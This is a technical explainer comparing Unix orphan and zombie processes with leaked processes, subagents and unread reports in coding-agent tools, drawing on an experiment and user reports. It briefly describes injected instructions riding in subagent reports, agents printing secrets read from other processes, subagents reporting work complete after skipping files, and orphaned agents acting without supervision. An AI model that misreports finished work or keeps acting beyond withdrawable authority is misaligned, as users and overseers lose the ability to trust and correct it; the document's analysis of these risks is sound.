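A harness can stop a whole process tree if it sets up a control group or a PID namespace in advance, but several widely used agent tools have left processes running after the work was over. The evidence comes from one controlled experiment and user reports, and most of it concerns commands and helper programs that agents had started. Cases where the agent itself kept calling a model are much harder to find.

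### What operating systems have and agents lack

Li and colleagues took 116 mechanisms from standard operating system textbooks, in 19 areas such as processes, files and networking, and looked for the counterpart of each in coding agents. Starting from textbooks let them record mechanisms that agents lack altogether, which a list of the agents' own features would leave out. They reached these verdicts:

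- 11 mechanisms are equivalent, with essentially the same behavior as in an operating system.
- 26 are degraded. The function exists, but its protection depends on the model following an instruction, or on a check that another route avoids.
- 65 are missing.
- 14 exist with different behavior. For example, a task ends when the model decides that it is done, with no independent test of completion.

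Nine of the 116 also raise a problem that operating systems don't have, such as tokens, which are both a computing resource and money.

Cleaning up orphans and zombies is one of the 65 missing mechanisms. Most of the 65 are protections, such as quotas and transactions, but some are conveniences, such as a debugger, so the total is not a count of security holes.

Thirteen experiments on Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI then tested 25 of the mechanisms. The results matched the earlier analysis for 16, made the description more precise for seven, and changed the verdict for two. One of those two was the process ID. All three tools provide a stable identifier for a running task, though not a reliable one, whereas agents had seemed from the documentation to have none.

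Li and colleagues estimate that at least half of the 116 mechanisms would still be missing if the untested verdicts changed at the same rate as the tested ones. The estimate is rough because they chose mechanisms that documentation could not settle and that were safe to test, rather than a random sample.

### Stopping a task by its ID

One experiment tested whether an agent can stop a background command it has started. Each run began in a fresh container with no internet access. The tools ran without their interactive interface, and a script issued the tool calls in place of the model, so the outcome depended only on the harness. The researchers ran the test five times for each tool and got the same result every time.

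| Tool | How it stops a task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code 2.1.289 | a tool named TaskStop | reported success and deleted the task from its list, but the process ran on under init |
| Codex CLI 0.160.0 | sends Ctrl-C to the task's terminal session | stopped the task precisely |
| Gemini CLI 0.62.0 | no stop tool | can list background processes but not stop them |

The researchers judged the results by the container's state, because a tool's output can be wrong. In another run, a tool printed "deleted" for a command that the harness had refused to run. Searching by name also misled them once, because the tool name `activate_skill` contains "kill".

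The false success occurs because the task ID refers to the wrapper shell that launches the command, not to the command's own process. Suppose the orchestrator's harness (process 4100) starts a shell (4110), which starts a web server (4111). The model receives a task ID for 4110. If the harness ends only that process, the server becomes an orphan and keeps running. The server now appears to the model to have stopped, and the harness no longer lists a task that the model could use to try again.

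Codex's method probably works better because Ctrl-C signals the whole foreground process group, which normally includes both the shell and the command. It would still fail to stop a command that ignores the signal or has moved to another session.

*MemMux* (2026) measured the same kind of leak while testing a program for running many coding agents side by side. Each agent in the test had one child process that held some memory. When the launcher killed only the agents, every child kept running. These leftover processes used 30.6 MiB after a run with one agent and 303 MiB after a run with ten. Neither tmux nor MemMux left any process behind.

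This result is expected from the kernel's rules, so the measurement mostly confirms that a launcher has to stop more than the processes it started directly. MemMux can also flag a process that has escaped from its task, but only if it observed the process before the escape.

Li and colleagues propose a task ID that covers a process and all its descendants, and a stop operation that the harness verifies. On Linux, a control group could provide both. They rank the problem this addresses among their lowest priorities, but their ranking is based on how many mechanisms each problem covers, not how much harm it does.

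### What the experiment can show

All five runs gave the same result, but the true rate of that result could still be as low as 57% at the 95% confidence level, so the researchers say only that they saw no exception. A script makes the same calls every time, so chance is probably a smaller concern than whether the test resembles ordinary use.

The experiment shows that the harness of Claude Code 2.1.289 could report a successful stop while the process survived, but not how often this happens to users. A real model might look at the process table and kill the leftover process. In the same paper's tests of conflicting file edits, real models kept the other party's change in all 99 valid runs, although most of the tools lacked a check for such conflicts. But a model has less reason to check the process table after reading that the stop succeeded. The result may also differ for a command that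 replaces its shell through exec, because the task ID would then refer to the right process.

Li and colleagues notified the vendors. Anthropic changed TaskStop on November 9, 2026, but the change only shortens long commands in the text shown to the model, according to Anthropic's changelog (2026). In early December, version 2.1.335 fixed a related fault in the VS Code extension that had left most background tasks, such as development servers, running on Windows after the user closed the chat, according to Releasebot's *Claude Code Updates & Release Notes* (2026). Neither change deals with a process that survives TaskStop, so the experiment is best read as a finding about version 2.1.289.

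Reliably stopping processes has become more important in Claude Code since November 4, when background subagents began moving any shell command that runs longer than three minutes to the background.

### Commands that outlive the agent

User reports describe what such leaks look like in daily work, but they can't establish how common the leaks are, because people who have no trouble rarely post about it.

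One user of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, found four test processes that had been running for 19 to more than 25 hours, each using about a full processor core. According to the report, *Agent shell commands survive after Cursor closes, leaving orphaned high-CPU processes*, they had kept running after Cursor closed and did not appear in its terminal panel. The user was running Linux inside Windows through the Windows Subsystem for Linux (WSL), and the processes' new parent was `/init`, with PID 2662. A cleanup script that looked only for processes whose parent had PID 1 would have missed them.

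Cursor's team replied that this was a known bug. The agent runs its commands inside a sandbox, which restricts what they can do, and the sandbox's wrapper process can hang while starting under WSL. The agent then retries, and nothing cleans up the earlier attempt. Some of the leftover command lines began with a kill command, so the agent had apparently tried to end a hanging test before starting the next.

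As a workaround, the team suggested switching to an older terminal tool that has no sandbox, which prevents leftover processes but removes a security layer. It also suggested a command that kills every process whose command line contains "bun test", including any tests the user started by hand.

Google's coding tool Antigravity has had a similar problem with finished commands. In *Completed Agent terminal tasks remain Running and leave uncancellable high-CPU log processes*, a user describes a test run that Antigravity still showed as running after it had printed its final result, 49 tests passed. The Stop Task button had no visible effect. Processes named `log`, apparently connected with the command, kept using the processor until the user ended them through the operating system.

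### Tool servers that pile up

Many of the reports concern tool servers, programs that give an agent access to tools such as a database or a web browser. These servers usually follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting tools to agents. A local tool server commonly runs as a child process of the harness and exchanges messages with it through standard input and output. A leftover tool server is an ordinary Unix process without a client, because it does not call a model to decide what to do next.

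The largest count of a single server comes from an Antigravity user who, after about 11 days, found 1,706 processes of a tool server that connects agents to MongoDB databases. According to *[Bug] All MCP server processes are orphaned after conversation ends*, each conversation started its own set of tool servers, and Antigravity did not stop them when the conversation ended. The example process in the report has a parent PID of 1, so it is a true orphan.

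The leak is credible, but the report's figures don't establish its exact size. The report lists about 65 MB per process and 14.4 GB in total, but 1,706 processes of that size would need about 111 GB. After the user killed the leftover processes, swap use (disk space used as extra memory) fell by about 28 GB, which matches neither total. The process count may also overstate the number of servers. Each server ran beneath a shell and a launcher whose command lines also contained its name, so the search command in the report counts all three.

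The user suggested signalling the whole process group when a conversation ends, with a periodic cleanup as a backup. A second Antigravity report, *[Bug] MCP Servers Spawn Per-Workspace*, describes tool servers accumulating on Windows and using about 10 GB of memory while idle. The report also proposes that Antigravity check for leftover processes from earlier sessions when it starts.

In Codex, the leak is tied to subagents. *The Subagent Resource Leak Problem* (2026) summarizes several entries in Codex's issue tracker:

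- In issue 12491, a user with five tool servers found 1,537 leftover processes of the JavaScript runtime Node, along with 1,319 zombies.
- Issue 17574 counts 791 leftover processes using about 13.5 GB.
- Issue 17832 counts 213 pairs of processes from a server for controlling web browsers, using 13.6 GB.

Each Codex subagent starts its own copy of every configured tool server, and each copy often needs two processes, a launcher and the server itself. When a subagent finished, Codex ended its shell commands but did not close the subagent's connections to the tool servers. At two processes per server, twenty subagents with three servers each would leave 120 processes behind, even if every subagent had finished normally.

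Version 0.120.0 partly fixed the leak by cleaning up tool servers when an application disconnected from Codex, but it did not clean them up when a subagent's session ended. Issue 17832 proposed an 11-line change to close the remaining connections, which would trigger existing code that sends SIGTERM and then SIGKILL to each server's process group. The issues were still open on April 18, 2026. Li and colleagues tested a later version of Codex, but their experiment covered commands and not tool servers, so it does not show whether the leak remains.

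The leftover servers may not be orphans. The summary says their parent is PID 1, but in *STDIO MCP Servers (Docker cmd) per sub-agent never release*, a user reports that the servers stayed only until Codex itself exited. If so, Codex was probably still the parent of the processes it had started, and they were unused children rather than orphans. Codex could still stop and reap them, but a search for orphans would not find them.

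Killing them by hand is risky for the same reason. *Codex Subagents spawn tons of MCP instances* reports that killing some servers that looked orphaned led to an error from a Codex instance that was still running. It then suggests telling the agents in their prompt to remove orphaned servers after each run. An agent that followed this instruction could make the same mistake and cut off another subagent's tools.

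Tool servers that an agent reaches over HTTP don't leak in this way, because the agent connects to a server that is already running instead of starting a local process. Somebody else has to manage the server's lifetime.

### Are there orphaned agents too?

A leftover test or tool server wastes memory and processor time. An orphaned subagent could also keep spending money on model calls and acting on files with whatever permissions it inherited.

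A process list does not easily show whether a leftover subagent is still working. A hanging test may occupy a full processor core, while a working agent uses little processor time because it mostly waits for the model's replies. An idle agent process can hold hundreds of megabytes of memory without making any calls. Better evidence of a working subagent would be new entries in its transcript, or charges that continue on the provider's usage page after the orchestrator has ended.

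None of the user reports here provides such evidence for an orphaned subagent. The closest is SynapseAI's *Task tool subagent processes not terminated after parent session ends (Linux)*, which reports that Claude Code subagent processes remained after the parent session had crashed, timed out or exited normally. As agent processes, they could in principle have called a model, but the page reports only that they used memory. The page is also a weak source because it cites an issue from Claude Code's tracker but attributes the problem to the configuration of OpenClaw, a different product.

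Another report, *Claude Code 2.1.29 failing to terminate spawned instances in Cursor Terminal* (2026), describes Claude Code subagent processes that did not end in Cursor's terminal on a Mac. Cursor replied that it would suspect a bug in its terminal if the same setup worked in the Mac's own terminal.

Some subagents appear orphaned only because of a display error. In *Zombie "Working" subagent tasks cannot be stopped or dismissed*, Cursor listed subagents as working although their transcripts recorded a successful end, and even a full restart did not clear the entries. In another thread, *CLI: GPT-5.6 Sol starts tons of tasks, and they never finish*, Cursor similarly explained that the subagents had most likely finished and that the entries were placeholders from calls the tool had interrupted or retried.

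In *Antigravity Icon says "X Agents Running" even if no conversation is happening*, an Antigravity user saw "6 agents running" with no conversation open and feared that the agents were using tokens. The user's quota had already run out, so continuing model calls are less likely, but it is unclear from the report what the six agents were.

The clearest case of unwanted model use after the end of a session involves a restarted parent rather than an orphaned child. In *Token/Request usage after responding to "AskQuestion" or after session end*, a Cursor user describes an agent that had ended its session while background processes were still running. When these processes ended, Cursor called the agent again, and it produced useless replies that used up tokens and requests at the user's expense. A notice that a child has ended, much like SIGCHLD, is useful to a parent that is still working, but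 here it restarted one that had finished.

Some agents keep running on their own by design, such as OpenClaw's subagents and the background sessions in Anthropic's Claude Code, but users who start such a session normally expect this.

Accidental cases may be hard to find because many tools run subagents inside the orchestrator's process. These subagents end when that process ends, but the commands and tool servers they started can keep running. Leftover processes are also easier to notice than extra model calls, since they slow down the computer and appear in its process list. Extra model calls may appear only as a slightly larger bill.

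## Why do zombies linger, and what is their counterpart among agents?

Unlike most of the leftover processes that users complain about, a zombie has already ended, but the kernel still lists it, as it does subagent C (4103) in the running example. The closest counterpart among agents is a subagent that has finished its work but whose report the orchestrator has not collected.

### From exit to reaping

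C becomes a zombie and then disappears in these steps:

1. C's harness calls exit with status 0. If a signal kills C instead, the later steps are the same, but the record names the signal.
2. The kernel frees C's memory and closes its files and network connections.
3. The kernel keeps C's PID, its exit status and a few figures such as the processor time it used. C is now a zombie, and the `ps` command shows it as "defunct".
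4. The kernel sends SIGCHLD to the orchestrator (4100).
5. The orchestrator calls wait and receives the status.
6. The kernel deletes the record, and a new process can get the number 4103.

Almost every process is briefly a zombie after it exits. If the orchestrator is already blocked in wait when C exits, it collects C's exit status and the kernel removes C's process table entry at once. A zombie lingers only when its parent keeps running and never calls wait for it. According to the POSIX Programmer's Manual, a process's lifetime ends when its parent obtains its status, so a zombie still counts as a process.

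Parents often miss a child because they call wait only once for each SIGCHLD. Signals of the same kind can merge, so if A and C end while the harness is handling an earlier SIGCHLD, it may get only one more signal for both. It then collects one child and leaves the other as a zombie. A careful harness calls wait repeatedly in non-blocking mode until no ended child remains.

### Why the kernel keeps the record

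A parent may be busy when its child ends. If the kernel deleted the child's record at once, an orchestrator that called `wait` a second later could not tell whether its child, C, had succeeded or crashed. The record also prevents the kernel from giving C's PID to another process.

SIGKILL has no effect on a zombie because there is no running program left to end. The kill command reports success, but the zombie stays in the process list. It is removed only when the parent calls wait, or when the parent ends and init adopts and reaps the zombie. Killing the orchestrator just to remove C's entry would do more harm than leaving the entry in place.

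A zombie uses no processor time and holds no open files, but it still takes up a PID, an entry in the process table and a few kilobytes of kernel memory. On Linux it also counts toward the user's limit on processes. The traditional range of Linux PIDs ends at 32,768, although many current systems allow about four million. The 1,319 zombies in Codex issue 12491 would fill about 4% of the traditional range. A harness that left that many zombies every day would use up the range in 25 days, and fork would then fail for every program on the machine.

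A parent that doesn't need its children's statuses can prevent zombies before they end by setting SIGCHLD to be ignored or by setting the SA_NOCLDWAIT flag. The kernel then discards each child's status and removes the child as soon as it ends. If the parent calls wait anyway, the call blocks until all its children have ended and then returns an error instead of a status.

A parent must explicitly ignore SIGCHLD to prevent zombies this way, because the default action leaves them even though it also ignores the signal. On Linux, the explicit setting survives exec, so a harness can inherit it from the program that launched it. The harness's children then run normally, but the harness cannot find out how they ended.

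### Orphans and zombies compared

| | Orphan | Lasting zombie |
|---|---|---|
| The process | is still running | has ended |
| Its parent | has ended | is running but has not called wait |
| What it uses | memory, processor time, open files | a PID and a table entry |
| Effect of SIGKILL | ends it | none |
| Who has to act | anyone who wants it stopped | the parent |

An orphan also becomes a zombie when it ends, and its adopter has to reap it. An ordinary init does this at once, but in a container the adopter may be a program that wasn't designed to work as an init.

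### Zombies in containers

Process 1 in a container is often the application the container was built to run, and many applications wait only for processes they started.

Suppose the orchestrator's harness is process 1, and A runs a test suite that opens a web browser. If the test suite exits without closing the browser, the harness adopts the browser. When the browser ends, the harness gets a SIGCHLD for a process it has no record of, and does nothing. Every test run can leave another zombie, and they stay until the container stops. The zombies hardly matter in a container that runs one short task, but a container that hosts agents for weeks may eventually become unable to start new processes.

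Small init programs such as tini and dumb-init solve this problem. They run as process 1, start the harness as a child, pass on signals such as SIGTERM, and reap every child that exits, including adopted ones. Docker's `--init` option adds tini to a container without changing the application. Bash can also reap adopted children as process 1, but it doesn't pass SIGTERM on to the harness, so the harness gets no chance to save its session when the container stops.

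A small init such as tini can reap only its own children. If the harness starts a process and doesn't wait for it, tini can't reap that process, because the harness is still its parent. If the zombies in issue 12491 were children of a running Codex, for example, tini would not have removed them.

### A finished subagent with an unread report

If C wrote its report to a pipe, the text stays in the pipe's buffer until the orchestrator reads it, and is lost if the orchestrator dies first. A Linux pipe holds 64 kilobytes by default. If the report is longer and nothing reads the pipe, C blocks while writing and remains a live process instead of becoming a zombie. An in-process subagent or a remote session leaves no zombie in the kernel either, and the harness or the service has to keep the report.

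Agent harnesses usually send a subagent's report to its parent without waiting for a request, as Claude Code does with its completion notifications. OpenAI's multi-agent feature, which lets developers run a team of agents through the OpenAI API, sends a subagent's final answer to its parent immediately.

A report can therefore reach the orchestrator's conversation and still go unused. Release notes from Trellis, which supplies working instructions for Codex and other coding agents, describe a Codex orchestrator that received notice that both of its subagents had finished, but kept waiting instead of reading their work. Trellis then added a fixed procedure for handling such notices to its instructions. This may well help, but it depends on the same model following the procedure.

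The word "wait" can also be misleading. An ordinary Unix wait returns when a child has ended, but the `wait_agent` action in OpenAI's feature waits for an update in the orchestrator's mailbox, which may be just a message from a subagent that is still working. For its hosted agent sessions, OpenAI warns developers that a completed wait does not mean the subagent has finished its task.

### Does a finished subagent hold a slot?

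A zombie keeps its place in the process table until its parent reaps it. Finished subagents in Codex seem to linger in a similar way. According to OpenAI's *Subagents*, a setting caps the number of open agent threads, and users can ask Codex to close completed ones. This suggests that a completed thread stays open and counts toward the cap until something closes it.

The model closes a thread with the `close_agent` tool. In the Codex source code change *feat: rename to get more explicit close agent*, the tool's description includes an instruction not to keep agents open when the model no longer needs them. The call returns the subagent's status from before the shutdown, so it does roughly what `wait` does for a process.

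Models do not always make this call. In *Sub Agent Limit Bug*, a Codex user who could normally run six subagents got the error "agent thread limit reached" after starting two. Waiting about 12 hours did not help, but restarting the editor and opening a new session did. Zombies also have no expiry time and disappear once their parent has ended. Another user blamed finished subagents that Codex had left open, and advised telling it to close each one after use. This is plausible but unproven, because the first user had also been giving subagents more work by hand, and some may still have been active. According to the last post in the thread, an update seemed to have fixed the problem.

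*Codex CLI Subagent Gotchas* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a session log from another bug report with 62 calls to start a subagent and only 15 to close one. Vaughan reads this as a strong sign of a leak, but the log doesn't show that 47 subagents were abandoned. With the default cap of six, at most 21 of the 62 calls could have succeeded if closing were the only way to free a slot. Many of the calls probably failed, or something else was freeing slots.

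The cap and the tool were both still present in Codex 0.149.0, according to Vaughan (2026), in *The Codex Agents Dashboard*, from August. Other systems count only subagents that are working:

| System | Default limit | What counts toward it |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 6 | open threads, apparently including finished ones |
| OpenAI's multi-agent feature | 3 | active subagents |
| Claude Code | 20 | running subagents |
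| OpenClaw | 8 per spawning session | running subagents |

OpenAI's multi-agent feature has no close action. The orchestrator can interrupt a subagent, and the subagent keeps its context. It can also give more work to a finished subagent. OpenAI's *Agents*, the reference for its hosted agents, still lists requests to close, interrupt, and resume a subagent. OpenClaw queues subagents above its limit, whereas Claude Code returns an error and instructs the model not to retry.

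Counting only running subagents toward the limit seems better, because the limit is meant to control spending and load, and a finished subagent makes no model calls. The model also doesn't have to clean up finished subagents, which it may fail to do. The exception is a finished subagent that still holds other resources, such as the tool servers that Codex left running.

### How long does a report last?

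The kernel keeps its record of a zombie until the parent waits for it. In Claude Code, the traces of a finished subagent last for different periods, according to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*. A subagent frees its slot as soon as it finishes, but the task list normally shows a successful one for another 30 seconds. Each subagent's transcript stays on disk in a separate file for 30 days by default, whether or not the orchestrator has used the subagent's report.

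In OpenAI's hosted sessions, a developer can look up each subagent's history in the session's saved records. According to Shi's *Codex Source Dive (III)*, which is based on a reading of the source code, a Codex subagent is a saved thread that the user can archive or delete together with its parent. One user in *Sub Agents are Fully Hydrating Parents Context* counted roughly 120 subagents in a single Codex thread. Codex caps open threads at six by default, so most of these were probably saved records rather than open subagents.

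A transcript on disk protects the work only if somebody looks for it before the harness deletes it.

### The report is the product

Init discards an orphan's exit status, which rarely matters because the program's real output is in a file or has gone to another program. But a subagent's report is often its real output. If C spent an hour searching the code for a security flaw and changed no files, discarding its report would lose all of that work.

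Claude Code avoids this in some cases by sending the report to a new recipient. When a developer runs it non-interactively with its fork mode turned off, a subagent can finish before the subagents it started in the background. Their reports then go to the main conversation.

In Unix, a parent can call waitid with the little-used flag WNOWAIT, which returns a child's status but leaves the zombie in place, so the parent can collect the status again later. This approach would suit agents better than an ordinary wait. A harness could deliver C's report but keep it marked as unread until the orchestrator confirms that it has used the report. If the orchestrator crashed between receiving the report and acting on it, a successor could still collect it.

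Declining a subagent's reports in advance is also riskier than declining a process's exit status. It might suit a subagent that only tidies the formatting of some files, since the files show the result. But if the subagent stopped halfway because it could not read a file, the orchestrator would not learn of it.

Reading a subagent's report takes up space in the orchestrator's context window, whereas a call to `wait` takes almost no time and returns a small number. Anthropic warns that many subagents returning detailed results can consume a lot of context. Ten reports of 2,000 tokens each would add 20,000 tokens. So an orchestrator, unlike a Unix parent collecting exit statuses, has a reason to leave some reports unread. The harness could keep the full reports on disk and first show the orchestrator one line from each.

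A report can also carry text that the subagent copied from a web page, including instructions aimed at the orchestrator. An eight-bit exit status is too small to hold such text. Claude Code scans each final report for text that imitates its own system messages and alters any it finds to read as ordinary text. It also labels the report as subagent output that carries no authority from the user. The scan does not determine whether the content is malicious, so the orchestrator's tool calls still go through the usual permission checks.

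### Who decides that a subagent has finished?

The kernel can reliably report that a zombie has ended, but not whether the program succeeded, because the program chooses its own exit status. The POSIX manual advises against exiting with 0 after a failure, but nothing enforces this.

A subagent finishes when its model writes a final answer instead of calling another tool, so the model itself decides when the work is done. If C was supposed to check 40 files and stopped after 30, it may still report that the check is complete. To discover the gap, the orchestrator would have to look at the transcript or test some of the files itself.

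The harness can sometimes detect that a subagent stopped before finishing its task. When a subagent in Claude Code reaches its turn limit, the harness marks its output as partial. An experimental Codex feature starts one subagent for each row of a spreadsheet, for example to review 40 files separately. Each subagent must call a reporting tool exactly once, and Codex marks the row with an error if the subagent exits without doing so. The developer can also specify the fields of the answer. These rules catch missing reports, but a subagent could still enter "low risk" for a file it never opened.

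A finished subagent may also start again. In Claude Code, a background subagent can end its turn while one of its commands is still running, and it can resume when the harness notifies it that the command has ended or when the orchestrator sends it a message. Unlike a zombie's exit status, which never changes, a subagent's report may therefore be out of date after the orchestrator has read it.

Sometimes the display marks a subagent as completed while it is still running. Artemonim, in *Subagents false complete*, reported that Cursor did this once the user had opened the subagent. A user who believed the display might start editing files that the subagent was still changing.

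### Forgotten children

A Unix program that has lost all its records of its children can still find them. It calls wait for any child, and the kernel returns the PID and status of one that has ended. When no children are left, the call returns an error indicating this.

An orchestrator's model can track its subagents only through its context window. When the conversation nears the window's limit, the harness replaces older parts with a summary, a step developers call compaction. Li and colleagues cite earlier research that found compaction drops standing constraints, meaning instructions that should apply for the whole task. A note that C is still working on a security review could disappear too. The orchestrator might then mark the work as finished without C's report, or start a second subagent on the same review.

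Published incidents of exactly this kind are hard to find, so the danger is mostly inferred from how compaction works. The nearest case is in another post in *Sub Agent Limit Bug*, where a user's Codex hit the limit while starting a fourth subagent, although it had earlier reported that the other agents were gone. The harness was apparently still counting them.

In Claude Code, the orchestrator can name a subagent and use that name to send it messages. If the user restarts Claude Code and resumes the session, names given before the last compaction no longer work, which is a documented gap. The subagent and its transcript still exist, but the orchestrator needs the subagent's ID to reach it. A person or the model can look up the ID in a file on disk.

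The harness can keep a list of agents, much as the kernel keeps a list of processes. Shi found that Codex saves the links between parent and child agents and restores them when a session resumes. OpenAI's multi-agent feature has a `list_agents` action, which returns every agent in the tree with its status and latest task message. The message helps an orchestrator that has lost track of C work out what C was for.

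The list helps only if the model requests it, which is unlikely once the model's context no longer mentions its subagents. Automatic delivery solves part of this problem, since C's report will arrive even if the orchestrator's context no longer mentions C, but it does not help when a subagent is stuck and never reports. The harness could cover that case by adding the list to the conversation after every compaction and again before letting the orchestrator finish.

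### Two meanings of "zombie agent"

Some writing on AI security uses "zombie" differently. JumpCloud, which sells IT management software, defines zombie agents in *What Are Zombie Agents?* (2026) as processes that still run and use resources but no longer serve a useful purpose. They have lost their connection to a human owner or a monitoring system and may still hold credentials. In Unix terms these are closer to orphans, and JumpCloud also calls them "orphaned instances".

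JumpCloud says that a child thread may not receive the termination signal if its parent process ends unexpectedly. On Unix, however, a thread ends when its process does, and a separate child process normally gets no such signal. The page offers no incidents or measurements, so it is better evidence of how people use the term than of how often the problem occurs.

Users of agent tools also use "zombie" in another sense. The Cursor user who complained of zombie "Working" tasks was seeing on-screen entries for subagents that had already finished.

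JumpCloud advises companies to find and terminate zombie agents, which is reasonable for a live agent that nobody owns. But a finished subagent with an unread report has already stopped running, and a cleanup tool that deletes its session may destroy the only copy of its work.

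## What authority does an orphan keep?

An orphaned process can still do everything it could do while its parent was alive. In Unix, a process gets its permissions from the user account it runs under, and the parent's death does not change that account. Subagents work in much the same way today, so one that has lost its orchestrator may still be able to change files, log in to services and spend money.

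### What a child process inherits

Every process has a user ID, a number that identifies a user account. Fork copies this number to the child, and exec normally leaves it unchanged. The main exceptions are programs such as `sudo`, which are set up to run with another user's ID. When a process opens a file, the kernel compares the process's user ID with the file's owner and permission settings. It does not check who the parent is or whether the parent is alive.

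The file descriptors a child inherits keep working too, because the kernel checks permissions when a process opens a file, not at every later read. Suppose the orchestrator opens a customer list and then starts subagent A, which inherits the descriptor. If an administrator later removes the user's access to the list, A can still read it.

Environment variables are named pieces of text that a process passes to its children. Developers often use them for secrets, such as the API key that lets a program call a paid service. The child has its own copy, which it keeps after the parent exits.

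A running process keeps its permissions even after the user's account is deleted, because it still has that account's numeric user ID. If an administrator later assigns the same ID to a new user, the old process can act on the new user's files.

For subagent A (4101) in the running example, the orchestrator's death changes very little:

| What A holds | Effect of the orchestrator's death | What would take it away |
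|---|---|---|
| The user's ID | none | ending A |
| An open file | none | ending A, or A closing the file |
| An API key | none | the provider disabling the key |
| Permissions set in A's harness | none, unless the harness has a rule for this | the harness |

These rules suit conventional programs, whose code determines in advance what they will do with their permissions. Leaving the user's permissions in place is riskier with A, because code does not determine in advance what its model will do.

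### Subagents have their parents' permissions

An orchestrator could in principle give a subagent fewer permissions than its own. Li and colleagues tested whether subagents in Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI could write files outside the workspace, the directory the agent is supposed to work in. They ran each tool five times in each of three permission modes. In all 45 runs, the subagent could write outside the workspace exactly when its parent could.

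The experiment covered only one kind of permission, and its subagents were not orphans. But a harness that does not reduce a subagent's permissions when the subagent starts is unlikely to reduce them when the orchestrator dies, unless someone has written a rule for that case.

Withholding a secret from a subagent may not help either. Li and colleagues found that under all three harnesses, a process could read the environment variables of another process belonging to the same user. Asked to read a secret this way, Codex CLI's agent printed it in all five runs and Claude Code's in four of five. Gemini CLI's model masked the secret each time before printing it, but the harness did not require this. An orphan that started without a key could therefore still get one from another of the user's programs.

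The researchers' test setup suggests a way to stop an orphan's paid model calls. They kept the key outside the container, and the agents reached the model through a relay, a local program that passed on each request. If a relay can tell agents apart, its operator can cut off one orphan without disabling a key that other agents need. The orphan could then no longer plan new steps, but commands it had already started would continue, and it could not use the model to wind down.

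### Does the authority lapse?

Having access is different from having authority. A former employee whose key card still works can enter the building but has no right to be there. Sharma and Shah (2026) draw a similar distinction in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, which proposes an architecture for systems of agents. In their view, running an action in a secure sandbox does not make it authorized.

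One can argue that A loses its authority when the orchestrator dies, even though its credentials still work:

1. The orchestrator delegated authority to A for a particular task.
2. Delegated authority lasts only while somebody can supervise its use and withdraw it.
3. With the orchestrator gone, nobody can do this for A.
4. A therefore no longer has authority to continue.

Arguably, an orphaned subagent keeps its authority because that authority came from the human user, and the orchestrator only passed it on. Similarly, if a manager sends an assistant to ask a colleague for a report, the colleague keeps writing it after the assistant goes home.

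**Where the authority came from.** The reply is right that the files, the API key and the bill belong to the user. But the orchestrator did more than pass on a request. The user may have asked for the project to be ready for release, and the orchestrator decided that the test suite had to pass first and gave that task to A. The user may never have heard of A. The reply therefore shows that A's authority cannot extend beyond the user's request, but not that the user wants this particular task to continue.

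Anthropic's guidance also treats an intermediate agent as a weak source of authority. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic says that when an agent relays an approval it could not have granted itself, Claude should treat the message as a report that someone approved. It adds that authority to approve cannot expand as it passes down a chain. If the orchestrator told A that the user had agreed to deleting a database column, A would have only a report of that agreement. After the orchestrator died, A would have to check the report with the user or against some other record.

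Much delegated access works without constant supervision. OAuth 2.0 is a widely used standard that lets one online service use a person's data on another, as when a calendar reads flight times from an airline. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) describes continued access while the user is offline as a key requirement for the standard.

Some agent tasks also need permissions that outlast a user's login session. South (2025) describes one in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which sets standards for online identity. An agent sets up accounts, equipment and benefits for a new employee. This can take weeks, so permissions tied to one login session would expire too early.

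However, the calendar's user can still withdraw access at any time. A weaker form of the claim therefore still holds, that somebody must be able to withdraw the authority and must know that it exists.

The orchestrator may come back. Sharma and Shah separate an agent's identity from its running instance, so an agent can restart or move to another machine without losing its authority. If the orchestrator's process crashes and a new one takes over the same identity, A's authority need not lapse in between. It would lapse only if the identity or its permission ended.

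Even if the orchestrator never returns, the user may be able to take its place. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes VERA, a system that handles a related problem by recording who has authorized whom as a network of links. If one link is revoked, an agent shared by several others keeps its access as long as another independent path of authorization is still valid. For A, this suggests asking whether the user ever authorized it directly. If A's only path runs through the orchestrator, the user is the source of A's authority but has not provided a second path. The user could create one by adopting A.

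So the argument shows that A should not continue indefinitely on an instruction that nobody can now confirm or withdraw, though A's authority need not end the moment the orchestrator dies.

The user may also have to answer for what A does after its authority has lapsed. South and colleagues cite the legal doctrine of apparent authority, under which people can be responsible for an agent's acts if a third party reasonably believed the agent was authorized, but they consider it unclear how such doctrines will apply to AI agents. In one case they discuss, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information its chatbot had given, and lost. If an orphaned A rents a cloud machine with the user's valid key, the provider has no way to know that the orchestrator is dead.

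### When the user is still present

If the orchestrator crashes while the user is at the keyboard, the user can stop A, let it finish or give it to another agent, so someone can still withdraw its authority. But this helps only if the harness shows the user that A exists.

Until the user responds, a reasonable rule would let A continue with reversible steps that its task clearly covers. A could run the tests again or save its changes on a separate branch. It would need new approval before deleting data, spending beyond its budget or starting more subagents.

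A also needs a way to reach the user without the orchestrator. South describes a standard called Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), which sends an agent's request for approval to the user's phone or another trusted device. The agent can do other work while it waits. It then checks for the decision at intervals, receives a notice that the decision is ready, or receives the decision itself.

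The request can include a message that explains the action. An orphan's message should also include the original task and the fact that the orchestrator has ended, because "A wants to delete the column" means little to a user who doesn't know what A is.

South also warns of consent fatigue, in which people who receive too many requests approve them without reading them. A crash that orphans 25 subagents at once could easily cause this. The harness could combine their requests into one list, with the irreversible actions at the top.

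### When the user is gone too

A user may be asleep or have left the company. Sharma and Shah treat an unavailable human as a failure that a system's policy has to plan for. The policy can set a time limit, name another approver, fall back to a safe action, or end the work.

When a user is only away overnight, an orphan's authority depends largely on what the user agreed to beforehand. The user can approve the website monitor's limits in advance but cannot foresee A's question about the two tests.

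The September 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec required every agreed scope of autonomous work to include a shutdown timer, which is a time or condition at which the model stops until somebody confirms a new scope. It also asked models to tell any subagents they direct about the relevant limits. An orchestrator's death could serve as such a condition, although applying the rule this way is an inference. OpenAI has since reorganized the document.

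When the user has left for good, somebody else has to take responsibility for the agent. In Entra, Microsoft's system for managing an organization's accounts, each agent identity should have a human sponsor, according to *Manage agent identities in your organization*. If the sponsor leaves the organization, Entra automatically transfers sponsorship to their manager.

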